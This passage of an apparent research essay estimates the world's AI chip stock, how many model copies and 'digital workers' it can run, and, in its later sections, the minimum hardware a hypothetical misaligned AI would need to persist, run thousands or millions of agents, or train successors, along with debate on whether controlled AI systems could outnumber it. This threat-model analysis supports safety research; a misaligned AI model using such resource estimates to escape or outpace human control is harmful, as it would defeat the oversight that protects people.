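Some of these chips were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

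Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference because sales have grown so fast. In its data, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total would still be above 18 million.

Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chip designers, such as Cerebras and Groq, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It thinks these probably add less than 10%. It leaves out gaming cards too, which could add a lot of capacity for small models, but a 32 GB card can hold only one layer of Kimi K3.

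The unit itself causes larger errors, because it ignores memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's data, companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 1.8 million H100s. Their real value for running models is somewhere in between. H20s running DeepSeek's R1 reached 36% of an H800's output, and at that rate the 1.5 million would be worth roughly 540,000 H100s. The unit also treats the H100 and H200 as equal, even though the H200 has 76% more memory.

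### From chips to copies

In May 2026, Epoch AI extended its calculation for one rack running Kimi K2.6 to all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. It assumed they were all in 72-chip racks, which gives 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of GB300s. The last two columns of the table follow from its totals at 35 tokens per second per copy.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens written | Total output, tokens per second | Running copies | Copies per rack |
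|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

The longest input is 16 times as long as the shortest, but it reduces the number of copies fortyfold because of attention. With 16 times as many tokens to read, the arithmetic for the weights grows 16-fold. Attention compares each token with the text before it, which is also 16 times as long, so its arithmetic grows 256-fold. On a GB200 rack, attention takes about a quarter as long as the weights when K2.6 reads 8,000 tokens, and four times as long as the weights when it reads 128,000. Reading the longer input therefore takes about 64 times as long. The arithmetic for writing 1,000 tokens grows only about tenfold, so the overall increase is roughly fiftyfold, close to the fortyfold drop in Epoch AI's rounded totals.

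The figure of 14 million is too low for most AI agents, because Epoch AI's calculation leaves out the reuse of caches between requests. In a test with real coding sessions, SemiAnalysis ran 384 at once on eight B300s serving DeepSeek's V4 Pro. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300 chips alone could hold about 72 million sessions, although the test set no minimum speed. Artificial Analysis's test, which used shorter texts, gives a similar total of 86 million agents, based on 4,100 per GB300 rack and 21,000 racks.

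Including the other 60% of the world's computing power would make all these totals 2.5 times as high if it served as many copies per H100-equivalent as the Blackwell racks. The real increase is probably smaller, because much of that 60% consists of older Nvidia chips, which handle agents poorly.

The same racks could run fewer copies of a larger model. K3 has about three times as many active parameters as K2.6, so they could run about a third as many copies of it on short texts. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is also significantly larger than K2.6.

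People were already using part of this capacity. Epoch AI quotes an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, about 560 million of those are output, as much as 16 million copies would produce at 35 tokens per second each. Some of that output surely comes from models much smaller than K2.6. Use had been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the supply of chips.

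### How fast the capacity is growing

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. As of July 2026, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin. Other suppliers were speeding up. Broadcom's TPU shipments, for example, doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

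When sales grow this fast, recently sold chips always make up most of the stock. If the stock grew from 12.6 million to 33 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, about 60% of its computing power then came from chips less than a year old.

The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than arithmetic capacity, according to Epoch AI's Jason Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The difference is partly due to newer chip designs replacing older ones.

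A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. In mid-2025, Blackwell chips accounted for about 3.5 million of the 12.6 million H100-equivalents. Suppose they can do four times as much agent work per H100-equivalent as the older chips, and all 20 million H100-equivalents added over the next year can do the same. If one H100-equivalent of older chips does one unit of agent work, the whole stock could do 23 million units at the start of the year and 104 million at the end. This 4.5-fold increase is almost exactly what Li found.

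The factor of four is only illustrative, because real additions also include TPUs and other chips that differ from Blackwell. But it isn't unreasonably high. The 41-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 in Artificial Analysis's test is about 16-fold per H100-equivalent, though better-tuned software accounts for part of the gap.

In this calculation, the additional growth ends once nearly all chips are as good as Blackwell. After that, agent capacity grows only as fast as the chips' total arithmetic capacity, unless a new generation of chips brings another large improvement.

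In its May article, Epoch AI projected that the world's capacity to run K2.6 would grow 3.4-fold per year, the rate it estimated for arithmetic capacity. It estimated faster growth, 4.1-fold per year, for total memory bandwidth. The arithmetic forecast now looks somewhat high because sales have grown more slowly since the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's January estimate of average growth since 2022, 3.3-fold per year, includes that surge.

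### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned 2.3 million.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta use many of their own chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much hardware five leading developers use.

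| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

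The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips.

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which was 31% of all chips sold and 38 to 51% of the 12 to 16 million in operation. The second share is the fairer measure, because a company can only use chips that are running. The other running chips served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and research in fields such as biology and robotics.

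The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together had 20% of the world's computing power and grew a third faster than the total would have about 80% within five years. They would then be buying most of the world's new chips and could not keep growing faster than chip production.

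Owners other than the five large cloud companies held about 29% of the total, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents. They include SpaceXAI, specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and Chinese companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the Chinese share includes chips made in China. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries, which would be 3.6 million H100-equivalents if the same shares apply to the stock at the end of 2025.

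At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of all AI chip capacity sold. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Fractions of the world's stock

The next table compares some installations with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and the estimated 33 million sold by mid-2026. The rows for a million copies assume that each type of hardware serves as many copies as it did in the tests and calculations described earlier.

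| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Share at the end of 2025 | Share in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance of K3 on eight B300s | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.6 million |
| One GB300 rack | 180 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10,000 B300s | 25,000 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,300 |
| One million copies of K2.6, 8,000-token inputs, Blackwell racks | 15,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,200 |
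| One million V4 Pro agents, GB300 racks | 44,000 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 740 |
| One million copies of K2.6, 128,000-token inputs, no reuse of the cache | 610,000 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 54 |
| One million V4 Pro agents, H200 servers | 710,000 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 46 |

A million agents could take up well under 1% of the world's computing power or more than 3%, depending on the chips. The same V4 Pro agents need 16 times as many H100-equivalents on H200s as on GB300 racks, so a reliable estimate of the number of agents that a share of the world's arithmetic capacity could run requires knowing the type of chip. A 1.5-fold error in the size of the world's chip stock would affect the estimate much less than the type of chip does.

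A million agents would need 244 GB300 racks, or about 17,600 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 40 times that much computing power, and owners outside the five large cloud companies had a combined total of about 130 times that much.

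## How much human work does one copy do?

A count of running copies is not a count of workers. A copy writes faster than a person thinks and can run all night, but it may need several hundred thousand tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, and some jobs it can't do at all. To convert copies into workers, someone has to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work:

workers per copy = tokens the copy writes per day ÷ tokens equal to one human workday

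A copy that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. Converting this into human work requires an estimate of how many tokens equal a given amount of human work. Such estimates are based on how fast people think, or on how many tokens a model uses for tasks that people have also done. An older method ignores tokens and compares the computing speed of the chips with that of the brain.

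### Thinking speed, tokens per task and brain arithmetic

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It took 380 words per minute as the speed of human thought, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure, the copy in the example does the work of 18 people. The result depends heavily on what counts as thinking. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits, or two to three tokens, per second would give about 70,000 tokens per workday, and the same copy would do the work of 60 people.

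Epoch AI's other conversion uses a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gave software tasks, such as debugging a program, to people and AI models. For a task that takes a programmer an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour workday of tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the copy would do the work of between half a worker and five workers.

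*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several methods of estimation and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. One method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another starts from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method, which suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

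These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do, and the minimum may be lower. They assume the right software and plenty of memory and bandwidth. Simulating how the brain works could take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that range from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of simulated neurons to 10²⁵ for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry.

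A copy of DeepSeek's V4 Pro writing 50 tokens per second uses about 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, one two-hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure. Since it works three times as many hours as a person, it would count as about one seventieth of a worker.

### From 19 trillion tokens to 7 million workers

To apply these conversions to OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens the company's models produced each day. The first estimate was based on hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic efficiency. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate, based on usage data, was about 20 trillion, from 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more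 for software that calls the model directly. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

| Conversion | One human workday | One copy at 50 tokens/s, all day | OpenAI in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 18 workers | 80 million workers |
| Tokens per software task | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 0.5 to 5 workers | 2.4 to 24 million workers |
| Brain arithmetic at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1/70 of a worker | 350,000 workers |

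Epoch AI combined the two token-based conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Epoch AI says the brain method gives about 100,000 workers and that its own estimate is around 500 times higher. Its figures don't support such a large gap. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.16 × 10²⁰ per second, equivalent to 116,000 brains. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers is 60 times that. Even 60 is too high for a fair comparison, because those brains work 24 hours a day and the workers in the token methods work eight. With eight-hour days, as in the table, the brain method gives 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20.

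An estimate based on cost is close to Epoch AI's median. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculates from METR's data that about $80 of AI use replaced 13 hours of human labor, or $6 per hour. That was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so each H100 could do the work of two experts while running. Epoch AI's median implies about five experts per H100. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on METR's software tasks.

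### Why the methods disagree

The two token-based conversions differ by a factor of 3 to 33 because a token of human thought and a token of model output represent different amounts of work. On a software task, a model uses extra tokens to write out plans and failed attempts that a programmer might never put into words. For other kinds of work, the model needs fewer tokens than a person. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need by the thinking-speed measure.

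*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, treats each copy as one worker that writes 100 tokens per second for eight hours a day. That equates a human workday with 2.9 million tokens, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for software. The post estimates that the whole world could support 6.8 million digital employees, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone, even though it assumes more than seven times as many chips. The totals are close because the post assumes less than half as many tokens per second from each chip and counts only one eight-hour shift a day. It also says that copies do much less human work per token in ordinary desktop programs, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

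The brain method gives fewer workers because its estimate of the computation in a day's work is far higher. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human workday takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 does a day's worth of software tasks with 6 to 360 times less. One explanation is that the brain does much more than the task, such as seeing, controlling a body and learning as it goes, while the token method includes only the computation a model needs for tasks it can already do. Another is that 10¹⁵ is too high. At 10¹³, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, OpenAI's hardware would equal 35 million workers, five times Epoch AI's median. At 10¹⁷ it would equal 3,500, so the brain method is too imprecise to contradict the others.

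### What researchers spent in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. The median for October was $2,400, according to a November follow-up reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

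OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra is $50 per million output tokens, so $2,400 would buy 48 million output tokens. That equals 200 days of human thought, or between 6 and 60 days of software work. The true figures are lower because much of an agent's bill is for input. In a set of eight-hour AI research runs that Milkweed cites, agents read 29 million tokens and wrote half a million.

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. A survey of 101 people gives a rough idea of what that time was worth. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If so, six people with agents are worth ten without, and the agents do the work of four people. Each of the six uses 5.7 agent-workdays and $2,400 a day,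 so matching one day of a researcher's work takes about nine agent-workdays and $3,600.

The question was hypothetical, the group was small, and the calculation mixes medians with an average. But the result is so far from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $1 to $10 per hour, or $8 to $80 per workday, that the difference is probably real. GPT-6 Astra's price per token is five times what Epoch AI assumed. Research is also harder than debugging, and some of the money goes to failed attempts. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

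Evidence on output also suggests that token counts overstate the gain. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Epoch AI counted the days on which a contributor to OpenAI's public Codex repository finished changes that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. These made up 8% of days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year before. AI models estimated the hours, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

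### The hardware behind the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's size or the hardware it ran on, so the following estimate assumes a model like V4 Pro, and texts and speeds like those in the test by Artificial Analysis.

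At 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, 10,000 agents need about 174 chips, or two and a half racks. At 1.4 agents per H200, they need about 7,100 chips in almost 900 servers.

The token count can be used to check the assumed speed. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens per second on average, somewhat faster than the 30 that the test probably required. At that speed, with the same total output per chip, the number of GB300s needed rises to about 240.

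The model's size matters more. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it may be much larger than V4 Pro. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's list prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Renting 174 chips for 88 hours would cost only about $150,000, even at an assumed $10 per chip-hour. Some of that fortyfold gap is profit, but the gap also suggests that Astra needs considerably more hardware per token than V4 Pro. With ten times as much hardware per token as V4 Pro, the agents would have needed about 2,400 GB300s, still only 0.03% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

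At 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday, this effort of 130 billion tokens equals 65 to 650 years of one person's work. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and many mathematicians had worked on it, so nobody would have expected another 65 years of ordinary work to settle it. The conversion rate comes from routine software tasks, so it is a poor guide to work at the limit of what people can do.

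### When more copies don't help

Adding copies speeds up a job only to a point, because some steps have to follow one another. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 hours, of which 10 are such steps and the other 90 can be divided perfectly among copies. Ten copies would finish in 19 hours, a hundred in 10.9, and ten thousand in just over 10. A hundred copies that each work twice as fast would finish in under five and a half hours, so once there are a hundred copies, doubling their speed helps more than multiplying their number by a hundred. This limit on the benefit of adding copies is known as Amdahl's law, and it is one reason to run fewer, faster copies on the same chips even though total output falls.

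The Navier–Stokes effort had steps of this kind. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution, which they had for at most 38 hours before the proof was complete. Even if more agents had worked from the start, the others could not have used the Euler solution until one group found it.

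The rest of the work was better suited to large numbers of agents. Groups tried different approaches, and only one had to succeed. Staff also used an AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI has not said how long 1,000 agents would have taken, so the benefit of using 10,000 instead is unknown.

Checking can also delay the work. After the agents found the proof, it took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. With such a checker, wrong attempts use chip time but little human attention. Most work has no automatic checker. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge each result, they can judge 32 in an eight-hour day, however many copies are producing them. Mistakes can also spread to later work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on October 6 and withdrew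 three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day.

People also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the first half of 2026. OpenAI expects the steps hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and to limit further progress. Experiments also need their own chips, and extra copies compete for those chips.

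Repeated attempts at a task help only if a copy has some chance of success. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance on every task of a certain length. Five independent attempts would then succeed at least once 95% of the time, so an operator who could recognize the right answer would need only five copies to reach that rate. But an average of 46% could also mean that the agent always succeeds on 46% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, in which case a million copies would complete no more tasks than one. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Copies of one model have the same weights and tend to have the same weaknesses, so their attempts are less independent than those of different people.

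Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarizes a test of frontier models on work from Epoch's own office. The models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. OpenAI's researchers similarly complained about their agents' judgment, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

For such work, a better model can be worth more than extra copies of the old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training AI models. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight.

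## What is the least hardware a misaligned AI would need?

The minimum hardware depends on what the AI is trying to do. It would need one server to keep running. Several thousand copies would fit on one modern rack, and a million would take about 240 racks. Training better models might take much more hardware, and we can't work out how much from the number of copies a set of chips can run.

The hardware a misaligned AI would need falls into four levels. At the lowest, it keeps a single instance of the model loaded and runs as many copies as fit beside it. The second level supports a team of about 4,000 agents, less than half the size of the group of 10,000 that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The third supports a million agents. At the fourth, the AI has enough spare computing power to train new models or improve existing ones.

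### Chips, power and rent

The table gives estimates for the first three levels, using DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The numbers of agents come from AA-AgentPerf results that NVIDIA published, in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4, each probably writing 30 tokens per second. The table uses 2.1 kilowatts per GB300, based on SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s. For the H200, it uses 1.3 kilowatts, Dean's estimate of what a whole data center needed per H100-equivalent in 2023. The rents are the cloud company Nebius's short-term prices since October 1, as reported in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. An H200 costs $5.40 per hour and a B300 costs $9.50, which the table also assumes for a GB300.

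| Level | Hardware | Chips | Power | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | B300 server | 8 | 17 kW | $1,800 |
| One instance | H200 server | 8 | 10 kW | $1,000 |
| 4,000 agents | GB300 rack | 72 | 150 kW | $16,000 |
| 4,000 agents | H200 servers | 2,900 | 3.7 MW | $370,000 |
| One million agents | GB300 racks | 17,400 | 36 MW | $4 million |
| One million agents | H200 servers | 714,000 | 930 MW | $93 million |

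For a single instance, an H200 server is cheaper than a newer B300 server. V4 Pro needs only four B300s, but those would still cost about $900 a day, almost as much as eight H200s. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one H200 server, and two of them cost slightly more than one B300 server, which can hold it. Running a million agents would cost 23 times as much on older chips as on new ones.

One instance of the model can do the work of more than one worker. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, the B300 server ran 384 coding sessions simultaneously, for less than $5 a day each. Someone who needed only one copy could run it more slowly on a desktop machine and pay less in total.

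Rents are less certain than chip counts, and they have been rising. Nebius raised its B300 price by 21% in October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 per hour in late November. Long contracts cost less. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.35 per hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, while Nebius was charging $3.85 for short-term use before its increase. The lower limit is the cost of owning the chips, which SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts at $2.31 per hour for a GB300 and $1.22 for an H200. At those ownership costs, a million agents would cost about $1 million a day on GB300s and $21 million on H200s.

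The figures in the H200 rows are probably too high, because nobody had tuned the H200's software for AA-AgentPerf as carefully as NVIDIA had tuned the GB300's. NVIDIA reports that on AgentX, a GB300 rack produced up to 15 times as much text per megawatt as an H200 server running V4 Pro. If the same ratio held for the number of agents, a million agents would need roughly 400,000 H200s instead of 714,000. That is still more than twenty times the number of GB300s they would need.

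Faster agents need more hardware. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027, a leading company will run a million copies at 500 words per second each, using 6% of its 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. That 6% is about a million H100-equivalents, over 20 times the computing power of the 17,400 GB300s in the table, which are equivalent to about 43,000 H100s. The difference is mainly because Dean's copies write about 22 times as fast.

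### Why training needs a separate estimate

The 714,000 H200s and the 17,400 GB300s in the table run the same number of agents, but the H200s can do 16 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. Since training depends mainly on arithmetic, the number of agents that a set of chips can run is a poor guide to how quickly those chips could train a model.

Training also has no fixed hardware minimum like the memory needed to hold the weights, but it takes a certain total amount of arithmetic, so fewer chips take longer. Sixteen H100s can hold and run V4 Pro today. Even if they had enough memory for training, which takes more than running the model, they would need about 20 years at half their rated 8-bit speed to do the 10²⁵ operations that went into training it. At the same efficiency, the 17,400 GB300s would need less than three days.

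Nobody knows how much computing power an AI that already had V4 Pro would need to produce a better model. Adapting an existing model to a new task can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips or more, and its developers first run many experiments to find out what works. In Dean's forecast, the company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. At those proportions, a million agents running on 17,400 GB300s would have about another 100,000 chips for experiments. A rich company might choose these shares, but a system with less hardware could run fewer experiments and improve more slowly.

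### Could human-level AI run on a gaming computer?

All these figures are for current models. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that future models could need far less hardware. He considers an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top gaming card, could run it at human speed. The estimate is for about three years after people learn how to build such an AI, which allows time to make it efficient.

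Byrnes uses the brain as an upper limit on the computing power needed. Starting from Carlsmith's report, he assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between brain cells, each passing on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. At one operation per signal, that is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, compared with 8.3 × 10¹³ for an RTX 4090.

Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, because a program can use the brain's methods without imitating its cells. As an analogy, he says a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes thousands of times as much work. He would therefore divide the estimate by perhaps 100, though he admits he has no justification for the exact number.

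The argument about memory is weaker. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold roughly 10 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorized at least 9,000 books. That would take five RTX 4090s with 24 gigabytes each, or a single B300. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

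Judging by current models, memory seems to be the harder requirement to meet. A copy of V4 Pro writing 50 tokens per second uses a twentieth of the arithmetic that Byrnes allows, but its file is 865 gigabytes, almost nine times his revised limit for the brain.

Jacob Cannell, who has written on the brain's efficiency, objected that Byrnes confuses the amount of information in the brain with the size of the circuit that uses it. In Cannell's view, the brain saves computation by spreading its knowledge over many connections, only a few of which are active at any time. GPUs are fast only at dense arithmetic, in which every number takes part. They would also have to read the connections from memory, and Cannell calculated that one copy would need the memory bandwidth of about 100 RTX 4090s. Another commenter allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, a total of 68 terabytes, which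 would fill the memory of 237 B300s. Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes would fill less than half the memory of one gaming card.

Byrnes replied that if the brain's layout saved so much computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. He roughly estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, does about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain's language areas. Cannell answered that the brain learns from far less text, and that learning so efficiently may require a large, sparse network. Neither had enough evidence to settle the matter. Cannell's bandwidth argument applies mainly to a copy running alone, since several copies could share some of the reading from memory. If he is right, the smallest installation would be larger than Byrnes thinks, but each additional copy might still need little extra hardware.

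Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and need much more computation to make up for it. He takes seriously the chance that his estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand or more. If it were a thousand times too low, one human-level AI would still need only a small cluster, since a thousand RTX 4090s have about as much arithmetic speed as 84 H100s, or half a GB300 rack.

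If he is right about how brains learn, a small installation could also be enough for the fourth level. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so "training" a brain takes about 20 times as much computation as running it for a year. Karnofsky's corresponding ratio for AI was several hundred million. At the lower ratio, an AI that could run on a gaming computer could also learn on a modest number of them, although Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes an older scenario of this kind, in which a small team's system uses very little computing power to improve itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months.

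### Outnumbered by AIs under human control

The main counterargument is that a misaligned AI with few chips would face opponents running on many more. If one server is enough for a human-level AI, a large data center can run a huge number of them, or a smaller number of much more capable ones. These could find the misaligned AI's mistakes, repair the damage it did and develop new defenses faster than it could find ways around them. Byrnes himself raises a version of this objection, about AI systems built by careless people and those built by large, responsible organizations.

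Large developers could run far more agents than a misaligned AI. The five that Epoch AI tracks were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they assigned 6% of that to defensive work, the share that Dean's company uses to run its AI researchers, they could run about 8.4 million agents at the GB300's rate (fewer in practice, since many of the chips are older). These agents would outnumber the 384 sessions on one B300 server by about 22,000 to one, and a workforce of a million by about eight to one.

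Byrnes doubts that large organizations would use their AI systems this way. They might not try, they might fail to coordinate, or attack might be easier than defense. His example is research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments have not banned even though many capable people and powerful institutions could work on the problem. More workers would not necessarily help, because the obstacle is disagreement about what to do. Byrnes also argues that some catastrophes depend on what an AI can do, however capable its opponents are. If one or a few copies could cause a pandemic, millions of others would help only if they had already prepared the world for it.

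The comparison also assumes that the AI systems on the human side are reliable. If the misaligned AI is a copy of a widely used model, millions of the agents counted as defenders share its weights and may share its aims. The balance would then depend on how many capable systems people could trust.

The argument from numbers is strong if the AI must compete over a long period, for example by doing better research or earning more money than everyone else. It is weaker if the AI needs to succeed only once. In some contests, better copies can also make up for smaller numbers. The newer model in METR's pilot gave people an advantage of less than two to one, which would help little against 22,000 opponents. But on a task that the weaker model cannot do at all, more copies of it may not help.

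Both sides can accept today's chip counts. Byrnes's estimate is about software that nobody had written in 2023, and he thought important new ideas were still missing. People who emphasize numbers doubt that one very capable copy can make up for few chips, or expect that any efficiency gain will also help owners of large data centers. The Navier–Stokes proof gives some support to both views, since it was mathematics at the highest level but took thousands of agents.

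### A legal limit of 16 H100s

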